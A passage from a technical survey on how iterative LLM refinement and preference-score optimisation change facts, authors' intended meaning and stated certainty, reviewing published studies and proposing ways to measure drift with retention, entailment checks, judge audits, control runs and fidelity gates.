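| Figures | 0.83 | +2.61 |
| Technical disclosure | 0.62 | +3.41 |
| Readiness to file | 0.21 | +1.57 |
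| Strength of the claims | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| Resistance to legal challenges | 0.04 | +1.58 |

The judge's average score for the strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects, was almost the same as the attorney's, but its scores were little help in telling which drafts had stronger claims. It scored figures far higher than the attorney did but ranked the drafts in much the same order. If the judge's score rises after a revision, the attorney would probably also see an improvement in the figures, but a higher score for the claims is only weak evidence that they improved. These results come from a single attorney, and Koike-Akino and colleagues caution that a higher score from the judge doesn't establish that a professional would see the same improvement.

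## What refinement does to facts and intended meaning

A patent attorney's score and a judge's score both mix content with presentation, so researchers can't use either to determine which facts a revision kept. For that, they have to compare the text before and after refinement with a fixed reference, such as an answer key, the writer's argument or the original document.

Few studies have measured what refinement does to facts and intended meaning when the method is designed to raise a preference score. Aligner was trained on preferred corrections, and TPO rewrites answers to earn a higher reward, but the published checks on both use only answer keys. In the experiments on intended meaning and on repeated rewriting, researchers asked a model for an edit, and no judge chose among the results. These experiments therefore show the effects of rewriting alone, and optimizing for a preference score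 could make those effects better or worse.

### Facts when the target is preference

Ji and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to check whether correction introduced falsehoods. The table shows how their 7B refiner changed the reliability of answers to TruthfulQA and the helpfulness of answers to BeaverTails, a set of mostly risky questions.

| Base model | Helpfulness (BeaverTails) | Reliability (TruthfulQA) |
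|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6% | -1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | +9.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 2 | +58.4% | +2.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | +51.0% | +3.2% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.2% | +9.1% |
| Beaver-7B | +21.9% | +10.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9% | +11.8% |
| Average of all 11 | +27.6% | +4.0% |

Reliability rose on average, but Alpaca-7B, Beaver-7B and Llama2-70B-Chat accounted for about 70% of the total gain. Alpaca and Beaver were weak models even in 2024. GPT-4's reliability fell with all three sizes of refiner, though only by 0.2% to 1.2%, which may be noise. Across the 11 base models, gains in helpfulness and reliability were nearly uncorrelated (about -0.04).

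Ji and colleagues conclude that their refiner adds no extra hallucinations, but a net score can't establish that. If reliability rises by 4 answers in 100, the refiner may have corrected 4 answers, or corrected 14 and introduced errors into 10 others.

TruthfulQA also doesn't test whether refinement preserves a draft's content, because it compares the final answer with the truth, not the draft. A refiner that ignored every draft and wrote its own truthful answers would score well. The questions come without a source like the museum's notice, so an answer can't misreport one.

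The best evidence on correctness for TPO comes from mathematics. Besides the gain from 61.8% to 71.2% on MATH-500 described earlier, Li and colleagues report gains for two models that already had preference training. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 66.4% to 71.6%, and Mistral-Small rose from 57.6% to 62.2%. Training the original 70B model on the same reward model's choices, instead of rewriting its answers, raised its score to only 63.4%.

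In a larger run, generating more answers raised preference scores much more than correctness. When Li and colleagues increased the number of answers per question from 15 to 120, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 40.5% to 55.7%, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 71.2% to 71.8%, or three more problems out of 500.

It isn't clear how much of the gain in mathematics comes from rewriting. TPO keeps the highest-scoring of all its answers, and Li and colleagues don't report MATH-500 results for using the reward model to choose among 15 ordinary samples. They also don't count how many correct drafts became incorrect.

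Preference training that changes a model's weights has a mixed record on facts. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models with DPO. GPT-4o mini then rated each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and a rating below 5 counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate fell in the two models that had hallucinated most, Qwen3-8B (from 42.4% to 30.2%) and Llama-3.2-1B (from 43.2% to 40.0%). It rose in the other five, including Qwen2-7B (from 18.2% to 23.8%), and the average barely changed, from 22.0% to 22.1%.

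Chaduvula and colleagues blame hallucinations on preference data that ranks confident wrong answers above plain right ones. They labeled every answer as factual or not and swapped the two answers in a pair when the preferred one was false and the rejected one was true. They also trained the model to learn a wider margin between true and false answers. The average hallucination rate then fell to 11.6%. This suggests that the harm comes more from which answers the comparisons reward than from preference training itself.

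Gemma-2-2B was an exception to the improvement, as it still hallucinated more than it had before any training. GPT-4o mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so the models may have partly learned its mistakes. Still, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has its own answer key.

### Errors corrected and errors introduced

To see what a net change hides, one has to count corrections and new errors separately. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did this for 29 open models that reconsidered their own answers. The models received no new information, and no preference score was involved. The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the *harm rate* is the share of right answers that it overturns. If a model is right a fraction $a$ of the time before revision, its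 accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1 - a) \times \text{recovery rate} - a \times \text{harm rate}$$

Zhang's results on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) show how much the outcome depends on the starting point.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 230 of 1,319 (17%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 381 (35.0%) | 122 (35.0%) |
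| Right answers overturned | 44 (19.1%) | 159 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | -1.1 points |

The 8B model changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose a great deal because it had so few right answers to lose. The 70B model corrected the same share of its mistakes and lost a far smaller share of its right answers, but its accuracy fell because it had more of them to lose. At the 8B model's rates of correcting and losing answers, revision would stop improving accuracy once a model was right about 65% of the time before revision.

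The same arithmetic may explain why Aligner improved Alpaca-7B more than GPT-4, and why DPO reduced hallucination only in the two models that hallucinated most. The 25.5-point gain may have come mainly from giving Llama-3.1-8B another chance to reason, since it scores much higher than 17% on GSM8K when it can write out its working.

Accuracy fell in 20 of the 28 models that Zhang tested on BoolQ, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. BoolQ is the closest of these to the museum example, since its answers also depend on a given text. Zhang also tried five wordings of the request with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while pressing the model to switch its answer made more right answers wrong than it corrected.

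Revision seems to work best when a model can check its own work. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models Boolean satisfiability problems, where a model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked by substitution. A second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

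On questions that are harder to check, refinement can spoil about as many answers as it corrects. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on one set of multiple-choice reasoning problems went from 35.0% to 34.5%. Revision corrected 12.75% of its answers but made another 13.25% wrong, which was more than a third of those that had been right. Across the larger collection these problems came from, Stav and colleagues found bigger gains on tasks that language-model judges rated as easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65.

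An outside source can provide a check that the task itself lacks. The web search in Gao and colleagues' system corrected the draft about breathing during sleep, and a short note on each error helped the model fix more errors in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. The notes came from someone who already knew what was wrong, so the gain is closer to an upper limit than to what an automatic verifier would achieve.

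A verifier can also prevent harm by blocking almost every change. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B had to say whether to keep or change each of its GSM8K answers, and an unclear verdict counted as "keep". It started and finished with the same 533 right answers out of 1,319 and corrected none of the wrong ones.

Revising only some answers can produce higher accuracy than revising all or none of them. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when a small classifier chose which answers to revise. Selective revision can also do worse than revising everything. On the causal reasoning test, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using its classifier left accuracy at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every classifier was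 tested on new questions.

### Changes to what the writer meant

Researchers can compare a model's revision of an essay with the writer's own, since there is no single correct answer to check the argument against. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student had revised their essay after receiving expert feedback. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. All three models had been through preference training, but no preference score guided their edits.

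The researchers converted each essay to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how far each revision moved it. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. All three models moved them farther and in a common direction, and GPT-5 mini's revisions ended up in a region that contained none of the human essays.

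The models also replaced more of the vocabulary than the students did. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two texts differ in how often they use each word. It was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 for the students' revisions and averaged 0.476 for Claude's general revisions.

Embeddings reflect tone and formality as well as content, so a large shift in a text's embedding doesn't prove that its argument changed. Individual edits are clearer evidence. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to revise for grammar, Claude reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", but still concluded that America wasn't ready and dropped the "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent, but don't count them in their main measurements.

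They also report that large shifts persisted when they asked for minimal edits. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the "minimal" prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." With the expert's feedback included, this prompt produced shifts of 0.225 to 0.312, similar to the shifts of 0.199 to 0.383 after a request to expand the essay.

Asking for grammar corrections limited the changes. The shifts were only 0.010 to 0.013 without the expert's feedback, compared with 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with it. These shifts were measured with a different embedding, whose scale may not be comparable. The feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model that followed it would go beyond grammar. A narrow request therefore seems to protect most of an essay, but the reversed comparison shows that it doesn't protect every sentence.

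Letting a model do the writing may affect the argument more. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Essays by those who relied on it heavily took no side 68.9% more often than essays by people without a model. However, participants chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

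The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone. A developer who measured only satisfaction would have missed both of these perceived losses.

A rewrite can also keep a claim but change how certain it sounds. Besides adding a date, the museum answer changed the draft's "should reopen" to "when it reopens". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, again without a preference score. One radiology sentence gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

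GPT-5.4 mini compared the certainty of each original and paraphrase without being told which was which. People often disagree about such comparisons, but the model's judgments correlated at 0.47 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. By this measure, 37.5% to 64.0% of the science paraphrases and 24.3% to 38.3% of the radiology paraphrases changed the degree of certainty. Across these and other rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, lowering it more often in radiology sentences.

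Belem and colleagues found that instructions helped only partly. When they told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of science paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so the overall bias toward certainty disappeared.

### Errors over many rounds

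If each round of refinement starts from the previous round's output, errors can build up. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own paraphrases up to five times. For science sentences, most of the change in certainty came in the first round, but for radiology sentences it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five, so the growth slowed but didn't stop.

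*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in chains of 100 rounds. In most chains, each round translated an English text into another language and back. One news item originally described a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a £50,000 car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the story was that a large rock had hit a small car, which received $50,000 in compensation.

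To measure the loss, a judge model split each output into small claims and checked them against the original. The average loss per round for news articles, on a scale from 0 to 1, depended heavily on the language and the model:

| Model | Through French | Through Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.007 | 0.038 |

These figures can't be simple averages over all 100 rounds, since 100 losses of 0.038 would add up to 3.8. They are more useful for comparing chains than for predicting where one will end. When chains combined French and Thai and alternated between the two models at random, the factuality score fell to 0.063 by round 10. It then leveled off, reaching 0.04 by round 100, only because it was already close to zero.

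Rephrasing in English is closer to refinement. Mohamed and colleagues asked for repeated rephrasings of 30 news articles, with an instruction to preserve the full meaning. The articles lost facts more steadily than they lost their original wording, and the loss of facts hadn't clearly leveled off by round 100.

Stricter instructions reduced the loss in translation, and so did lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At temperatures near zero, the factuality score dropped slightly for two rounds and then stayed level. A model that always picks the most likely word gives the same output for the same input, so once a round returns its text unchanged, every later round will too. The unchanging text may still be unfaithful. Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most likely word increased changes in certainty after a single rewrite.

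Larger models lose content too, at least on demanding edits. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They asked for an edit and then for its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into files by type of expense and merging them back in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original document, so they compared each result with the original, using a scoring program written for each field. The table shows how much of the original survived.

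| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

In a longer test, GPT-5.4's score fell to 79.7% after 10 edits and 58.7% after 100. It lost about 2 points per edit over the first ten and 0.2 points per edit over the last ten, so the decline slowed but did not stop. Later rounds repeated earlier kinds of edit, which may partly explain the slowdown.

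All of these models now have successors. GPT-5.4 came out only 16 months after the version of GPT-4o in the table, so current models may well lose much less. Restructuring a document of several thousand words is also harder than polishing a chat answer. Refinement usually stops after a few rounds (TPO's main results used two), so the early rounds matter most, and much of the damage in these experiments occurred in those rounds.

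How much the models preserved depended heavily on the kind of document. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved essentially everything, but less survived in prose and unusual formats. Tools didn't prevent these losses. When GPT-5.4 could run code and edit files directly, its score after 20 edits was 68.3%, slightly lower than without tools.

Individual documents mostly changed in jumps, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Many rounds left the text almost intact, and about 80% of the total loss came from occasional failures in which an edit and its reversal together lowered the score by at least 10 points. By the 20th edit, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had included at least one such failure. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Readers are less likely to notice altered content than a missing paragraph.

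## How to measure drift in refined text

Readers often miss altered content, so an evaluator has to compare texts claim by claim against references chosen in advance. The measurement below needs a refiner, a judge, a set of prompts and some hours of human checking.

### Scoring each round

The prompts should include some that come with a source, like the museum's notice, and some that ask for facts the evaluator can look up. For each prompt, the evaluator saves the draft, the answer after every round and the judge's score for each. The evaluator then splits every text into claims and computes three numbers for each refined answer:

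- retention: the share of the draft's claims that the refined answer keeps
- support: the share of the refined answer's claims that the source supports
- accuracy: the share of the refined answer's claims that are true

Each faithfulness measure has its own plot against the preference score, with one point per round, starting from the draft. If the points move up and to the right, both scores are improving, but if they move down and to the right, that kind of faithfulness is falling as the preference score rises. The plots can show opposite trends, because correcting an error lowers retention and raises accuracy.

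Every round should be compared with the original draft. If each of ten rounds keeps 98% of the claims in the text before it, only about 82% of the original claims may remain. Comparing neighboring rounds as well shows where a loss occurred. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a tool that does this for the notes AI systems store about past conversations, tracing each loss to the rewrite that caused it.

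"Kept" needs a careful definition. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study how language models revise paragraphs from research papers. They give each original claim one of six labels: kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped (limited to the tested settings), retracted or dropped. Changing "should reopen" to "when it reopens" strengthens a claim, but a simple count might treat it as kept. Liao and colleagues also calculate their margins of error by resampling whole papers. An evaluator of refinement should likewise resample whole prompts, because claims in the same answer are often right or wrong together.

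### A draft with ten claims

Suppose a draft makes 10 claims. The refined answer keeps 8, alters 1, drops 1 and adds 5, for a total of 14. The source supports 3 of the 5 added claims. Assume that the source is correct and complete, so a claim is accurate if and only if the source supports it, and that the 8 kept claims and the dropped one are true. The change in accuracy then depends on whether the altered claim was true before and after refinement.

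| | Alteration introduced an error | Alteration corrected an error |
|---|---|---|
| Draft claims kept | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| True draft claims kept | 8 of 10 | 8 of 9 |
| Supported claims in the draft | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Supported claims in the refined answer | 11 of 14 (79%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Unsupported claims, before and after | 0 → 3 | 1 → 2 |

Retention is 80% in both columns, so it can't distinguish a new error from a correction. Counting only the true draft claims raises it to 89% in the second column. Support is still lower than in the draft because two of the additions are unsupported, but the refined answer has three more true claims and only one more unsupported claim. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. A student looking for an overview might accept it, but a patient reading about drug doses should not.

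Corrections can make up much of the drift. Liao and colleagues had GPT-6-astra revise paragraphs to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Two PhD students then checked 58 of the original claims against the full papers. An automatic tracker had labeled most of these claims retracted. The students agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims, and that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary. All of these changes, including the warranted ones, would have lowered the model's retention score.

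The same study shows why the plot should include the preference score. AI reviewers rated these revisions 1.22 points higher on a 10-point scale than versions the model had only polished. When another model deleted only the unsupported qualifications from revisions by four models, the AI reviewers' ratings fell by an average of 0.82 points. Yet the PhD students agreed that 36 of 60 such qualifications were redundant. Four human readers also found GPT-6-astra's revisions harder to read than its polished versions, rating them 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for the polished versions.

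### Wording, embeddings and likelihood

Counting changes by hand is slow, and most automatic substitutes measure something slightly different from drift. Edit distance, which Ji and colleagues used to adjust how much their refiner changed the text, measures changes in wording, so it works well for finding answers that a refiner left alone but not for finding those whose meaning changed.

Some other checks are nearly as easy to run. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares 91,953 rewritten abstracts with their originals by length, by embedding similarity, and by the share of numbers and capitalized terms that survive. For each of the 23 model versions tested, at least half of the rewrites kept every number. These checks catch a lost figure or name, but not a number moved to the wrong claim or a false sentence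 with no number in it.

Embedding distance is meant to capture meaning. If $e(\cdot)$ is a text's embedding, the distance between a draft $y_0$ and a refined answer $y$ is usually

$$D = 1 - \cos\big(e(y_0), e(y)\big)$$

The cosine distance between the embeddings of the original and refined texts is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. A large distance doesn't always indicate a change that matters. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, had language models solve programming problems whose descriptions they altered step by step, and measured how far each model's explanation moved from its original one. More than half of the explanations that moved by 0.30 or more came with code that still passed the original tests. An important change can also produce a small distance, because replacing "spring" with "autumn" in a long answer changes its embedding only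 slightly.

Another option is to compute how likely the base model $\pi_0$ would have been to write the refined answer to prompt $x$:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This measure scores a single answer of $T$ tokens, whereas KL divergence compares collections of answers. A low score means the base model would rarely produce that text, but the text may be a correction from a web search, and a popular misconception may score high.

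A more useful version also computes the likelihood with the draft in the prompt and subtracts $L$ from it. If the difference is near zero, the draft didn't help predict the refined answer, which suggests the refiner ignored it. Anyone relying on this version would first need to check it against human judgments of drift.

### Entailment and questions in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Running it in both directions separates additions from losses. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use this method to follow claims through five rounds of summarizing. They first check whether the new text contradicts the original claim. If it doesn't, the two directions determine the label:

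| New text implies the original | Original implies the new text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | Expanded |
| No | Yes | Contracted |
| No | No | Drifted or lost |

The museum rewrite is an expansion because "The wing reopens in early April" implies that it reopens in spring, but reopening in spring does not imply early April. Replacing an announced date of 3 April with "spring" would be a contraction.

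These models score implication by degree, so the evaluator needs cutoffs. Cao and Dou chose 0.30 for entailment and 0.65 for contradiction because these best matched a person's labels for 145 outputs. When one model wrote all five summaries, the share of outputs equivalent to the original claim fell from 74.7% after the first round to 62.7% after the fifth. With a different model in each round, it fell from 93.5% to 31.3%. After one round of the single-model chains, the average embedding distance was only 0.062, although the entailment model found contradictions in 10% of the outputs.

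A single label is too crude for a long answer. In the 14-claim example, neither text implies the other, so the label would be "drifted or lost" at best, even though 8 claims survived intact. It is better to compare claims individually. Cao and Dou do this for additions by splitting each output into small units and computing

$$\text{UDA} = \frac{\text{units that neither the original nor the evidence supports}}{\text{all units in the output}}$$

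In the example, unsupported detail accretion (UDA) is 3/14, or 0.21, if the altered claim is false, and 2/14, or 0.14, if it corrects an error. UDA counts any claim copied from the draft as supported, even a false one, so it misses inherited errors. Splitting the text into units can also cause mistakes. If "The museum may close the shop and reopen the wing" becomes two units, the second loses its "may".

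The two-way questions that Ryou and colleagues used to compare images could also be adapted to text. A language model would write questions and short answers from the draft, then independently from the refined answer. For each question $q$ and answer $a$, let $s(y)$ be how much reading text $y$ raises the average log-probability per token of $a$, compared with seeing the question alone. Then

$$\text{Lost} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}_0|}\sum_{(q,a)\in\mathcal{Q}_0} \max\big(s(y_0) - s(y),\, 0\big)$$

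$$\text{Added} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{(q,a)\in\mathcal{Q}} \max\big(s(y) - s(y_0),\, 0\big)$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_0$ contains the questions from the draft and $\mathcal{Q}$ those from the refined answer. In the image version, Ryou and colleagues let a gain on one question offset a loss on another when they measure missing content. Cutting each term off at zero prevents this.

The model would generate the question "When does the wing reopen?" from the refined museum answer, with the answer "in early April". The draft gives that answer little support, so it would count as an addition. Replacing the draft with the notice would test whether the source supports the answer. The method can only detect changes that the generated questions cover, and they might well not cover how certain the reopening is. The human ratings that support the method are of images, so the text version would need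 its own validation.

### Checking claims against a source

The most direct way to find unsupported additions is to split an answer into single claims and check each one against a reliable source. The FActScore metric measures the share of claims that pass. Cao and Dou note that ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies. The metric doesn't penalize dropped claims, so an answer reduced to one supported claim scores 100%.

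Wording also affects the scores of automatic checkers. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) rewrote summaries in seven ways meant to preserve the facts, such as paraphrasing, simplification and logically equivalent negation. The scores of all six metrics they tested changed. MiniCheck, a model trained to check sentences against documents, was among the steadiest but had trouble with the negations. BARTScore, which measures how likely a summary is given its source, fell for nearly every kind of rewrite of legal summaries. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that hedged rewording shifted a verifier's confidence significantly, while more assertive wording had a weaker effect. A refiner that changes only an answer's style could therefore appear to change how well the evidence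 supports it.

Whoever or whatever checks refined text for drift should have the full source. Liao and colleagues tried a language-model judge that saw only a list of each paper's methods and results. Two PhD students reviewed a sample of its verdicts and agreed with 9 of the 12 "supported" verdicts but none of the 12 "overstated" ones.

When there is no source to check against, repeated runs can reveal guesses. SelfCheckGPT, as Cao and Dou describe it, has a model answer the same question several times and looks for details that vary, since facts the model has learned should stay fairly constant. An evaluator could run a refiner ten times on the same draft. If six outputs contain "early April", three contain "mid-March" and one has no date, the date is probably invented. But a refiner that writes "early April" every time would pass, even if that date is false.

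### The Semantic Audit

Many studies use a language-model judge to decide whether a rewrite preserves meaning. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested such judges in November 2026 with a method called Semantic Audit, which inserts a known change into a text and checks whether a judge still detects it after the surrounding prose has changed.

Kaliutau changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages on different topics. Forty changes affected modality (such as "may" becoming "will"), 29 affected frequency or quantity ("often" becoming "always") and 11 affected precision ("roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent"). In the bare version, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the broader rewrite, Gemma 4 31B reworded everything except the sentence with the planted change, which it had to copy exactly.

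Four judges compared each version with the original and decided whether it preserved the meaning. They judged the broader rewrites a second time with a short checklist covering claims, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causes. Approving a passage whose meaning had changed counted as an error.

| Judge | Bare change | Broader rewrite | Broader rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
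| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

The table shows false approvals out of all usable verdicts. On topics with a usable verdict in both conditions, the broader rewrite raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. The checklist reduced them by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM. No judge approved a bare change and then rejected the broader rewrite of the same passage.

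The judges sometimes noticed the change. DeepSeek rejected an edit that only changed "often" to "always", but it approved the broader rewrite while noting a minor "shift" between the two words. It seems to have treated the rewrite as a close enough paraphrase, so the checklist may work mainly by setting a stricter standard.

The error in automatic drift scores can therefore depend on how much a refiner rewrites. Suppose two refiners each change an important qualifier in 20% of their answers, but one leaves the rest of the text alone and the other rewords all of it. At DeepSeek's error rates without the checklist, the measured drift would be about 16.7% for the light editor and 4.4% for the heavy one. The heavy editor would look almost four times as faithful, although both changed important qualifiers equally often.

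The audit's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new wording, because a review of 24 broader rewrites found possible further changes in meaning in 20 of them. Those changes should have made the passages easier to reject, though, so the rise in approvals is more striking. The audit also tested only subtle qualifiers, and a judge might notice a wrong date more reliably.

It is also unclear how often the checklist makes a judge reject a good paraphrase. The only acceptable texts in the test were originals with an added heading, and GLM with the checklist still rejected 8 of these 77. An evaluator who uses a judge should therefore plant known changes in a sample of refined answers, include real paraphrases that a person has approved, and report how often the judge misses the changes and how often it rejects the paraphrases.

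### Control runs

A drift score has to be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is a copying run, in which the "refiner" returns the draft unchanged. Retention should be 100%, and any measured drift is an error in the instrument. A refiner can therefore get perfect retention just by copying. When Cao and Dou gave each model a structured record of the claim, its source and its status, 97% of the outputs in the single-model chains were still equivalent to the original after five rounds. The average embedding distance was 0.006, so the models had probably copied most claims almost word for word.

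A paraphrase run shows how much drift comes from rewriting alone. The same model is told to reword the draft and preserve its meaning, with no score to maximize. Liao and colleagues ran a similar comparison over three rounds. When GPT-6-astra only polished a paragraph, the automatic tracker flagged 0.2% of the authors' claims as retracted in every round. When the model criticized the paragraph and then revised it, the share was 25.3% after one round and 17.4% after three. The request to address criticism therefore caused almost all of the retractions. Where writers have revised the same drafts themselves, as in the essays that Abdulhai and colleagues used, their revisions are another useful baseline.

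A third control is the run without a draft, suggested earlier for DiffPO, which measures how much two answers to the same question overlap when neither is based on the other. *PeerReveal* (2026) makes this comparison with reviews of research papers. For each claim in a human review, it finds the most similar claim in another text, then averages the similarities on a scale up to 100. AI rewrites of the human reviews scored 78.4, while AI reviews of the same papers written from scratch scored 62.9. The rewrites were about 42% of the way from the no-draft baseline to a perfect match. A language-model judge rated 97.9% of the rewrites of machine-learning reviews faithful, so a perfect match is probably too high a standard for reworded text, and the paraphrase run gives a more realistic upper limit.

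Finally, best-of-$n$ sampling from the base model shows how much accuracy and support change through selection alone. If the refiner generates 15 answers per question, as TPO does, $n$ should also be 15. If this control reaches the same preference score with the same loss of accuracy, the judge's preferences are enough to explain the loss. If the refiner loses more accuracy, the rewriting is probably adding errors. Retention is less useful here because a separately written answer isn't meant to preserve the draft.

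### Using a drift score as a gate

A drift score can also control refinement. A gate accepts a rewrite only if it passes a check, and otherwise keeps the earlier text. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, use one to adjust the reading level of a passage without losing its content. Their score is

$$\text{Fidelity} = 0.45\,R_e + 0.35\,R_n + 0.20\,R_k$$

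where $R_e$, $R_n$ and $R_k$ are the shares of the source's named entities, numbers and keywords that survive. A rewrite needs at least 0.72 to pass, and some local edits need 0.85. A rewrite that loses half of the numbers and nothing else scores 0.825, so it passes the looser limit and fails the stricter one. Over 240 runs, the system reached the target reading level in 92.5% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model, with an average fidelity of 0.92 to 0.93. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the gate detects removed content but not altered content. It would also miss any number of false additions.

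Kwon's gate checks for lost qualifications, such as when "someone said Alice was promoted" becomes "Alice was promoted". It uses word lists, which work well for negation because English has few ways to express it. In tests on text annotated by experts, the lists found 94% of negations, but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions to a source.

Whether the gate or a language-model judge caught more flawed text depended on the kind of text. On 44 real stored notes, 20 of them flawed, the gate caught 95% of the flawed ones, and 73% of its warnings were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30% and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50%, with fewer false alarms. On 46 examples with deliberately unfamiliar phrasing, the gate caught 58% of the flawed ones and Haiku caught 92%. Using both would make sense, though these samples are small. An optional detector for added content found only 8 of 27 unsupported additions.

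Other gates judge whether a revision is an improvement. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tested one on writing tasks by having a separate critic model compare revisions with their drafts. The critic preferred about 70% of the revisions the gate accepted and 51% to 52% of those it rejected. The gate was clearly better than chance, but it rejected many revisions that the critic preferred.

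A gate that selects which answers to revise may only limit the damage from revision. In one of Zhang's tests on causal reasoning, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy from 81.7% to 40.4%. With a gate, accuracy was 80.5%, still slightly lower than with no revision.

Retrying until a rewrite passes a faithfulness check is risky because, on hard prompts, most of the rewrites that pass can be unfaithful. Suppose the check accepts 90% of faithful rewrites and 20% of unfaithful ones. If half of a refiner's attempts are unfaithful, about 18% of the accepted rewrites will be unfaithful. If 95% of its attempts at a hard prompt are unfaithful, that share rises to about 81%. The system should therefore limit the number of attempts and return the original draft if none of them passes.

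### Deciding when to stop

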